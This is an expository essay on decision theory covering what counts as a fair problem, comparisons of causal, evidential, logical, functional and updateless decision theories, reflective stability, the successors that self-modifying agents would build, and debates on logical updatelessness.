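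Yudkowsky considers a problem fair if its outcome depends only on which decisions the agent makes, including decisions that others have forecast. The agent's genes, name or method of reasoning must make no difference except through those decisions. Newcomb's problem qualifies, except in Nozick's original form, where the predictor leaves box B empty if she expects the agent to toss a coin. The problem is also unfair if the predictor hates followers of some theory Q and leaves box B empty for them whatever they would choose. Everyone might as well take both boxes then, and the low winnings of Q's followers don't count against Q.

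CDT fits a smaller class of problems, in which the outcome depends only on acts the agent has already performed. No agent can do better than a well-informed causal agent on these problems, so CDT is reflectively stable over them. Newcomb's problem falls outside the class because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has not yet made. Yudkowsky admits that this boundary is somewhat natural, since agents within it are responsible only for what they have done.

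LDT fits the larger class, and its supporters have enlarged that class along with the theory. In 2010 Yudkowsky allowed outcomes to depend only on decisions that the agent actually faces at some point. Under Arbital's account of functional decision theory, they can depend on how the agent would behave in any situation. This includes the counterfactual mugging, in which an agent that sees heads wins or loses depending on what it would have done on tails.

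Each side, then, calls a problem fair when its own theory accounts for everything that matters in it. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises this objection against Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim that functional decision theory (FDT) does at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems. He asks what it means for an outcome to depend only on the agent's behaviour. If evidence is enough for dependence, EDT will often do best. If dependence is about what would happen if the agent acted differently, causal theorists will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is "tailored to FDT".

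#### Reasons to prefer the larger class

Supporters of LDT can reply that their class of fair problems contains nearly all of CDT's, so a theory that does well on it is more widely useful. Arbital grants that there are exceptions. Suppose a powerful being would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if LDT in particular recommended picking up a certain $20 bill. A CDT agent picks up the bill and believes that a follower of LDT would have got the same result by doing the same. The problem therefore looks fair to the CDT agent, but a follower of LDT has to leave the money on the ground.

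A better reason for preferring the larger class is that people do predict each other. In Yudkowsky's version of Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver would have to spend $20 on food and fuel to rescue a stranger who might pay her $100. She needn't care whether he is rational. For her purposes, he could be a box that either produces $100 in town or doesn't. Problems in which others respond to an agent's future choices therefore arise without anyone setting out to punish causal reasoning.

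Yudkowsky adds that any influence of this kind, even 0.0001, makes the causal calculation inaccurate. But a slight inaccuracy often leaves the choice unchanged. If the predictor is right 50.01% of the time, a follower of LDT values taking one box at $500,100 and taking both at $500,900. It takes both, as a CDT agent does, and neither would pay to change. Faint influences make CDT unstable only when they would alter what the agent does. That is more likely when the agent has to choose exact amounts, such as how much money to put into each of several investments.

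#### What the test separates

Yudkowsky describes an agent called Gloria to show what stability over the larger class requires. For each possible decision, she knows what people who make it receive, and she makes the one with the best result. No other agent can do better on these problems, so she never has reason to change. But this follows from how he defines her, and it leaves open whether any worked-out theory would always recommend the same decisions.

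Yudkowsky also argues that a causal agent who made a fully general resolution to handle such problems would turn herself into Gloria. This claim seems too strong, because in the early-scan problem Gloria takes one box and a CDT agent's successor takes two.

The table shows whether each theory is stable for an agent that expects only one kind of problem. It treats son of CDT as newly installed.

| Theory | Only acts performed matter | Newcomb's problem, scan still to come | Newcomb's problem, scan already over | Evidential Blackmail, message still to come |
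|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Stable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| EDT | Stable | Stable | Stable | Unstable |
| Son of CDT | Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| LDT | Stable | Stable | Stable | Stable |

CDT fails the test only in problems where the predictor has not yet gathered her information. Someone who considers such problems unfair can say that CDT passes, but someone who thinks they are common has a reason to reject CDT as a permanent guide for agents that can change themselves. EDT fails on a different kind of problem, although it would pass if Newcomb's problem were the only test.

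The last two rows are identical, although son of CDT and LDT disagree about what to do when the scan is already over. A larger class of fair problems can rule out more theories, but it doesn't separate these two as long as each judges its successor by its own calculation.

### Judging theories by success

One response is to judge theories by an outside measure. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares decision theorists to researchers testing medicines, who vary the treatment, hold fixed everything that doesn't depend on it, and see how patients do. In Newcomb's problem, we can vary either the act or the agent's decision theory. Taking both boxes does better by $1,000 if we vary the act, but theories that recommend taking one box do better if we vary the theory, because the predictor responds to which theory the agent has. Greene therefore thinks someone can accept causal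 reasoning and still favour taking one box.

Greene sets conditions for these imaginary experiments. The agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited power to calculate, and nobody rewards or punishes it for the theory itself. Poisoning all the patients who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective, and the possibility that a demon might kill followers of CDT doesn't show that CDT is ineffective either. Greene also wants a theory to succeed in more than one problem. Followers of EDT usually get a million in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but not in a version where both boxes are transparent. In the smoking lesion problem, the choice of theory doesn't affect the lesion, so the better theories recommend smoking.

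This approach easily rules out Alphabetical Decision Theory, whose followers do badly in most problems. It less clearly favours LDT over son of CDT. Greene starts each causal experiment when the agent can adopt a theory. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, Greene says, the case tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's decision theory. For an agent that can adopt a theory at 7am, the same rule has us vary the theory, hold the 6am scan fixed and compare the results. CDT picks its successor by this same calculation, so the winner is son of CDT. To prefer LDT, one needs an earlier starting point, or a measure that compares average winnings regardless of what the choice of theory causes.

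The same difficulty affects the "cohesive" theory that the philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. He holds that we have some reason to prefer one theory to another if we expect its followers to be generally richer. His theory tells agents to choose as they would have bound themselves to choose, judging by the beliefs they would have before seeing any evidence. An agent that already acts this way should have less need to bind or replace itself.

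Greene objects that the theory's advice is unclear if we read it causally. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. Binding oneself to take one box helps only before then, and it is hard to say how likely an agent with no evidence about the date should think it is that the forecast hasn't been made yet. With the usual stakes and a nearly perfect predictor, one box is better only if that probability is above about 0.001. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might avoid this problem, since it doesn't rely on causes and times, but suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment.

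Schwarz doubts that functional decision theory is more successful than even CDT. In one of his examples, a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin someone if exposed. The victim is certain never to face anything similar again. A follower of CDT pays and escapes. A follower of functional decision theory refuses, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, and is ruined. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane". Among people already facing the demand, followers of CDT do far better.

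A reader replied that followers of functional decision theory will seldom face the demand, so they still do better on average. Schwarz agreed that this is often true of purely selfish agents, but he thought it more appropriate to compare how people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there. He admitted he couldn't prove this was the right test. Rachel and Irene have the same disagreement over whether to compare agents who face different options.

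Schwarz's Procreation example is harder to answer this way. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So a follower of the theory has children, while a follower of CDT remains childless and is happier. The same reader objected that the story would need an endless line of ancestors if every father certainly reasoned this way. Schwarz replied that he meant the connection to be only probable.

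The miserable father wouldn't necessarily want to become a follower of CDT. If his theory recommended switching to CDT here, his own father would probably have switched too and remained childless. So he calculates that he does better by keeping his theory. A follower of CDT in the same position would also keep CDT, because nothing he does now can affect whether he was born. Both theories are stable in this problem, even though they give opposite advice.

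### Choosing a theory for an agent to keep

People who want to build agents have a more practical reason to care about stability. A designer gives an agent a decision theory to determine how it will act. If the agent can rewrite itself, and the theory is unstable over the problems the agent expects, the agent will soon be acting on something else. It would be simpler to begin with a theory the agent would keep. Arbital notes that LDT's developers approached decision theory from computer science, where it is a severe objection to a theory that no sufficiently advanced AI would use it "for longer than 500 milliseconds".

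Arbital adds that CDT leaves us with two subjects to study, rational decisions and the complicated program that a rational agent would force on its later self, whereas LDT leaves us with only one. We would be suspicious of a theory of evidence whose rules were the usual ones, except that we should believe everything Fred from accounting tells us. Arbital sees the successor's special treatment of 7am as a similar blemish.

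The practical argument is a good reason to find out what an agent will become, but it doesn't by itself favour LDT. A designer who wants a stable agent could install son of CDT from the start. She might prefer LDT because she expects her agent to meet people with old information about it, but then she is relying on LDT's results as well as its stability.

She could also accept the argument and keep CDT as her own theory, like Garfinkel's engineer, who accepts the CDT criterion but gives her two AI systems a procedure that cooperates.

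Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime. He denies that the answer must be functional decision theory, since someone might punish agents that use it. He also suggests changing what the agent cares about instead of how it decides. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each clone cares about the other's sentence as much as her own. If the other stays silent, confessing raises their combined sentence from two years to ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. A follower of causal decision theory who cares about her clone therefore never does worse by staying silent.

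In the same way, a proud agent that would rather suffer than give in to blackmail can refuse to pay and still follow CDT. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people preferences like these, and he recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* for a fuller account. An agent with such preferences has less reason to replace its decision theory in these cases. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in the real world. A drawback of his proposal is that an agent designed to love revenge will still want it when it does no good.

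Another solution is to prevent the agent from rewriting itself. In 2018 Yudkowsky conceded that CDT could probably serve for a first powerful AI system with a limited task, provided that the system thought only about things fairly near to it in space, time and probability and was not superintelligent in every field. It should also be unable to modify itself freely, so that the other restrictions stay in place. But he thought its designers should understand LDT, because otherwise they wouldn't know which restrictions a CDT system needs. He still rejected CDT for a system without those restrictions, because he expected followers of LDT to exploit both the system and any successor it built.

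## Choosing a policy in advance instead of building a successor

Followers of CDT and EDT build successors because they expect their later selves to make choices that they would now like to rule out. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is an attempt to get the same benefit without a successor. A follower of UDT does what it would have wanted to commit itself to if it had considered its present situation beforehand, even if it never made a resolution or rewrote any code.

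### How the rule works

A follower of UDT chooses among policies, which are complete rules from possible observations to acts. In the version that Demski and colleagues call UDT 1.1, the calculation has two steps:

1. Find the policy π with the highest EU(π) = Σ P(o | the agent follows π) × U(o).
2. Perform the act that this policy prescribes for what the agent has observed.

In the first step, the agent uses its prior probabilities, which are its credences before it observed anything. It uses its observations only in the second step, to identify which part of the policy applies.

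In Parfit's Hitchhiker, let the fare again be $1,000 and the stranded agent's life be worth $1,000,000 to it, and suppose the driver reads its intentions correctly with probability q. Then the two policies are worth:

Pay in town: q × $999,000

Refuse in town: (1 − q) × $1,000,000

If q is 0.99, these come to $989,010 and $10,000, and paying is better as long as the driver predicts slightly better than chance. The prior probability of getting lost in the desert multiplies both figures, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Once the agent is in town, it looks up what the better policy prescribes there and pays, even if it had never thought about such drivers until then. A CDT agent's successor also pays, but only if the CDT agent installed it before the driver looked.

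Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to compare policies. An agent that considers every policy can still choose the policy of doing whatever seems best given its observations, but an agent that always acts on its latest observations can't imitate other policies. They trace the idea partly to David Gauthier, who by 1994 was recommending that people choose whole policies.

### Why choosing a policy is not enough

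"The agent follows π" is ambiguous in the same way as "the agent performs the act". On a causal reading, the agent imagines changing its policy and holds fixed everything the change wouldn't affect. This gives an updateless version of CDT. Soares and Fallenstein test it on Retro Blackmail, where the researcher makes his forecast from the agent's original code. The causal calculation again holds his forecast fixed, so the updateless causal agent pays, as CDT's successor does.

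Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a second change is necessary. When the agent considers an option, it should imagine its decision algorithm producing that option wherever anyone runs the algorithm or reasons about it. If the algorithm outputs a refusal, the researcher who analyzes the code predicts the refusal and never deploys the virus. Refusing then costs nothing, while paying costs $100 million. They call what the agent imagines a logical counterfactual, and credit the idea to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who arrived at it independently. Logical counterfactuals are harder to define than causal ones because the agent has to reason about what would follow if a fixed calculation gave a different result.

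Wei Dai, who invented UDT, isn't sure that this is the right second change. In a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), he says he declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory because he thought logical counterfactuals might be unnecessary. Ordinary conditional probabilities, applied to statements about what the algorithm outputs, might be enough. These probabilities also favour refusing in Retro Blackmail, as they do for a follower of EDT.

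### When the later self knows more mathematics

Both versions assume that the agent can choose its whole policy at the start and only has to look up the answers afterwards. Real agents also learn by calculating, for example when they work out the millionth digit of π, and an agent following UDT is supposed to choose its policy without taking such discoveries into account. Hiding the digit from the agent isn't enough, because it might calculate the digit while choosing the best policy.

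In 2016, Garrabrant proposed limiting how much calculation goes into choosing the policy. The agent knows and uses whatever it can work out within the limit. It treats the results of longer calculations as observations, and its policy specifies what to do for each possible result.

Such a policy can be a single program instead of a table. The program does all the longer calculations and then gives the act that the table would have listed. So in this setting, an agent chooses a policy by choosing a program that its later self will run with more computing power.

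That also describes son of X. If an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, its early self picks the program that its later self will run, and that program is by definition the early self's successor. The program is also updateless about mathematics, because it follows a choice made before the agent knew the results. Garrabrant concluded that the two ideas are the same. He had earlier complained that son of X was opaque and unmotivated, but he now claimed that the best available decision theory becomes son of X when the agents following it have to calculate.

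#### A digit of π in place of a coin

Counterfactual mugging can use the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and if it is even she pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if asked. An early self that can't calculate the digit gives each parity a probability of one half. A program that pays is therefore worth $4,950 to it, as with the coin, and one that refuses is worth nothing, so it installs the program that pays. Years later the strong self calculates the digit, finds that it is odd, and hands over $100. An early self that could already calculate the digit would have known that paying would only lose money, and would have installed a program that refuses. If p is the probability the early self gives to the digit being odd, paying is worth $10,000 − $10,100 × p, so the early self favours paying unless it is more than 99%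 sure that the digit is odd.

An updateless agent's later self can still use what it has learned. Suppose someone offers an even bet of $100 on the digit's parity, with no predictor involved. A program that calculates the digit before betting wins $100, while one that guesses wins nothing on average. The early self therefore wants a program that uses the digit when betting and disregards it when the predictor asks for money.

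A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) found a difficulty when he wrote the mugging out as a small program. The agent searches only short proofs, while the predictor searches proofs long enough to work out what the agent will do but too short to settle the coin. The agent pays, because it can prove that paying yields −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, but it can't prove that refusing would lose the prize. An agent too weak to calculate the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard to calculate, so it can't rule out that the predictor can prove the coin came up in the agent's favour. In that case, her condition for rewarding the agent would hold whatever it did.

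Another participant replied that an agent reasoning with probabilities could become confident of this from experience, without proof. The commenter agreed that this might work. The agent could then spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor with high expected utility, and run it. He added that nobody knows what form the successor would take.

### How much the early self should know

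Garrabrant's proposal leaves open how much calculation the early self may do and which decision theory it uses to choose the program. He noted that people often assume it uses EDT. The choice of theory matters if the predictor made her forecast before the agent chose its program. In that case, as with the coin, an early self that uses EDT would still install a program that pays, but one that uses CDT wouldn't.

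The amount of calculation is harder to settle. The discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* mentions a version of the mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many quick tests the early self should apply first. Suppose the number has 100 digits and isn't in fact prime. The predictor asks for $100 because it isn't, and would have paid $10,000 if it were. An early self might stop at any of these points:

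| What the early self has worked out | Credence that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how common primes are | 1 in 2 | $4,950 |
| How common primes are among 100-digit numbers | about 1 in 230 | −$56 |
| Also that this number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | about 1 in 61 | $65 |
| That the number isn't prime | 0 | −$100 |

The early self goes from paying to refusing, back to paying, and then to refusing again as it calculates more. The idea of acting as one would have committed oneself to act does not determine which row is right.

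Wei Dai, who had proposed something similar to Garrabrant's scheme in 2011, made this his main objection. If the early self has too little time, its probabilities for mathematical statements may be so poor that it makes a terrible choice. If it has too much, it may learn facts that weaken its bargaining position, such as what another agent has already committed to. He also expected the choice of a time limit to cause a harmful race. If several groups are building AI systems, each has a reason to give its system's early self less time than would otherwise be best, so that the system commits before the others and they have to take its commitment as given.

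Garrabrant didn't claim to have an answer. He planned to leave the time limit adjustable and try to prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if the limit is high enough. A proof wouldn't determine which limit to choose, but it might show what an agent with a well-chosen limit would be like.

#### Policy selection with a logical inductor

Abram Demski worked out a scheme of this kind in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). It uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. That policy can then consult the inductor after a much longer run. In the mugging with a mathematical coin, the agent pays as long as the coin's outcome is too hard for the brief run to predict.

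The scheme also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can calculate what she predicted. If the agent does this before choosing, it will take both boxes because that pays $1,000 more. She will have expected this and left box B empty, so the agent will get only $1,000. But if the predictor can simulate the brief computation that chooses the agent's policy, the agent can do better by choosing a policy before it calculates her prediction. At that point it can see that a policy of taking one box will lead her to fill box B, so it adopts that policy and gets $1,000,000.

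How early the agent has to choose its policy depends on the problem. In another of Demski's examples, someone creates an agent only after checking that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. This method leads the agent to plant flowers only if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists.

Demski calls the scheme a "dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on how long the first run should be. If the run is too short, the agent's beliefs aren't yet sensible, and if it is too long, the agent already knows what it needed to disregard.

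*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes these cases by who benefits. In the version of Newcomb's problem, the self that gives up $1,000 also gets the million. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes only to a possible self that the payer no longer believes is real. Whether paying is a good policy depends entirely on the prior, so a poor choice of early self does more damage than in Newcomb's problem.

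### Worlds that turned out to be impossible

Vladimir Nesov thought the trouble lay in how the agent's values are stated. In his comment on Garrabrant's proposal, he said that UDT tries to solve two problems at once, one of which is coordination between versions of an agent in different situations. UDT coordinates them by having them all run the same procedure, which is like getting cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma by making the players identical. This approach becomes awkward as soon as some versions have more computing power than others. Nesov believed that even unrelated agents could cooperate, and Wei Dai asked how he knew this.

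The other problem is that agents stop caring about possibilities once they have ruled them out. Nesov regarded this as a failure to preserve values. In his view, building a successor stops the loss but doesn't undo it. He suggested giving all versions of an agent one fixed definition of what they value, while letting them decide in different ways. The definition would have to make sense even in a world with different physical laws and give weight to every other situation the agent might have been in. He thought either requirement was manageable alone but said he was "utterly confused" about how to meet both.

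His suggestion resembles one of the four routes to updateless behaviour in *Disentangling four motivations*. The essay asks what could persuade someone who doesn't already follow UDT to act like someone who does. It finds that each route leads somewhere different:

| Reason for paying in a counterfactual mugging | Applies if the agent first considers the problem after learning the result? | Extends to a digit of π? |
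|---|---|---|
| The agent committed itself earlier, as son of X | No | Yes, if it didn't know the digit when it committed itself |
| It cares about what happens in other possible worlds | Yes | Hard to justify, since the other world is impossible |
| It suspects that it is the predictor's simulation | Yes | Unclear |
| It rejects other theories and adopts UDT outright | Yes | Depends on the prior it adopts |

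A coin that landed tails might have landed heads, and someone might care about a world where it did. But if a digit of π is odd, there is no possible world in which it is even, so it is hard to see whom the agent would be helping. As one way out, the essay mentions that the predictor may have bet on the opposite parity in some other world. It concludes that there may be no compelling reason to disregard mathematical facts that an agent knew from the start. It finds the first route relatively unproblematic, but only for facts the agent learned after its commitment.

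One reply to the essay treats the problem as a negotiation between three agents. The first knows that the digit is odd, the second is imaginary and "knows" that it is even, and the third doesn't know. The first agent has no reason to care about the second, who couldn't exist, but it can care about the third, who has to take both of the others seriously. The reply explains how an impossible agent could matter indirectly, but it gives no reason to defer to the third agent, which was the point in dispute.

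### Agents that never learn

Recent work on UDT has mostly been about the drawbacks of trusting an early self that knew little. Demski's *In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024) describes a predictor who comes back every week. She tosses one coin at the beginning, and it lands tails. Each week she asks for another $100, and if the coin had landed heads, she would have paid $10,000 for every week in which she foresaw the agent paying. By the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an agent that follows UDT pays forever. After 100 weeks it has given away $10,000 for the sake of a possibility it has known from the start to be false. Some readers didn't mind this result, because they saw it as just one counterfactual mugging with larger stakes.

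In his more worrying example, an agent's prior gives some weight to a world whose lizard inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. If the reward is worth $1,000,000, a credence of 1% is enough to make refusing the better policy, since 0.01 × $1,000,000 is more than 0.99 × $4,950. A follower of UDT never stops taking the lizards into account, whereas a follower of CDT or EDT would stop once it saw that it was on Earth.

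An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities like this one. One reader objected that for each such world there might be an opposite one, in which the lizards punish refusal. Demski conceded that he had overstated the point but doubted that everything would cancel out.

One way to restore learning is for the agent to update on everything it learns, but only after a delay. Demski uses this condition mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn. He doesn't insist on it as a rule of rationality, and mentions that one could instead keep UDT and restrict the prior. He is looking for a condition that separates the cases where an agent should update from those where it shouldn't. With a delay of ten weeks, an agent would pay the returning predictor ten times and then stop. Before the toss, this plan is worth 10 × $4,950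 = $49,500, so the agent keeps some of the benefit of being updateless. However, it is no longer reflectively stable by the standard of its original prior, under which it should pay in the eleventh week too. Demski answers that an agent with a broad and ignorant prior would probably want to modify itself anyway. In the discussion, a critic argued that the delay doesn't remove the conflict, because for any particular piece of information the agent must either use it or give up the benefit of using it.

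Martín Soto makes a similar criticism in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He grants that UDT is exactly right for someone who has a prior and only wants to maximise expected value under that prior. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complicated environments, because they get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

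In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth asks how far back the early self should be. Some supporters of UDT would go back to before the agent existed, in case someone reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point the early self would know only what it could work out by pure reason. Wyeth mainly objects that an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

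He prefers son of EDT, which makes its commitments using everything it knows at the time. But he admits it has much the same weakness if it can modify itself as soon as it exists, when it still knows almost nothing. He thinks it would be unsafe to let a new agent modify itself unless someone could undo the changes.

### Whether the two complaints still apply

If an agent never learns any mathematics, UDT answers the complaint about opacity, because there is no successor to work out and anyone who knows the agent's prior can calculate in a single step what it will do. The theory also has a motivation of its own, though causal theorists who think it irrational to pay in town will reject it.

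If an agent does learn mathematics, its behavior is again hard to work out, because whether it pays when the digit of π is odd depends on what its early self could calculate and which theory that self used. Garrabrant made a similar point in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). An agent that disregards only ordinary observations hands control to a simple policy it understands, but one that disregards mathematical discoveries has to hand control to a more powerful agent it doesn't understand. He compared this to the problem people face when they want a powerful AI system to act on their behalf.

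Demski's scheme suggests that the opacity could be limited. He says the scheme is "not quite just a reformulation of son-of-X", because the policies that do well in the familiar problems are short and leave most of the thinking to the later inductor. One of them just takes the act with the highest expected utility according to the later inductor's probabilities. An observer could understand such a policy without being able to predict everything it would do. But the scheme allows the early self to choose any program, with no guarantee that it will be short.

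The identification may also be less exact than Garrabrant thought. Finnveden argued that EDT's successor acts on its parent's correlations with other agents, and a comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT* extends this to UDT. Someone who decides today what an AI system will do is probably correlated mainly with other people, whereas the system, deciding a thousand years later, might be correlated mainly with other advanced systems. The person would want the system to act on the person's correlations, but if the system redid UDT's calculation, it would use its own. Demski replied that any proof of stability needs assumptions, and that it is reasonable to assume the correlations don't differ in this way. The commenter agreed that this would answer the argument but thought it a large assumption to make about real agents.

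If logical updatelessness and son of X are the same thing, every reason to adopt the first is also a reason to adopt the second. Following a policy the agent would have committed to earlier is more appealing than obeying a program because the agent's parent wrote it. But this appeal depends on the earlier standpoint deserving some authority, and the main reason to defer to the earlier self is that it didn't yet know certain facts. That ignorance is useful when a predictor rewards it and harmful otherwise. CDT's successor gave special importance to 7am because its parent happened to install it then. A logically updateless agent gives the same importance to the point it reaches after a certain number of calculation steps, and nobody has found a principled way to choose that number.
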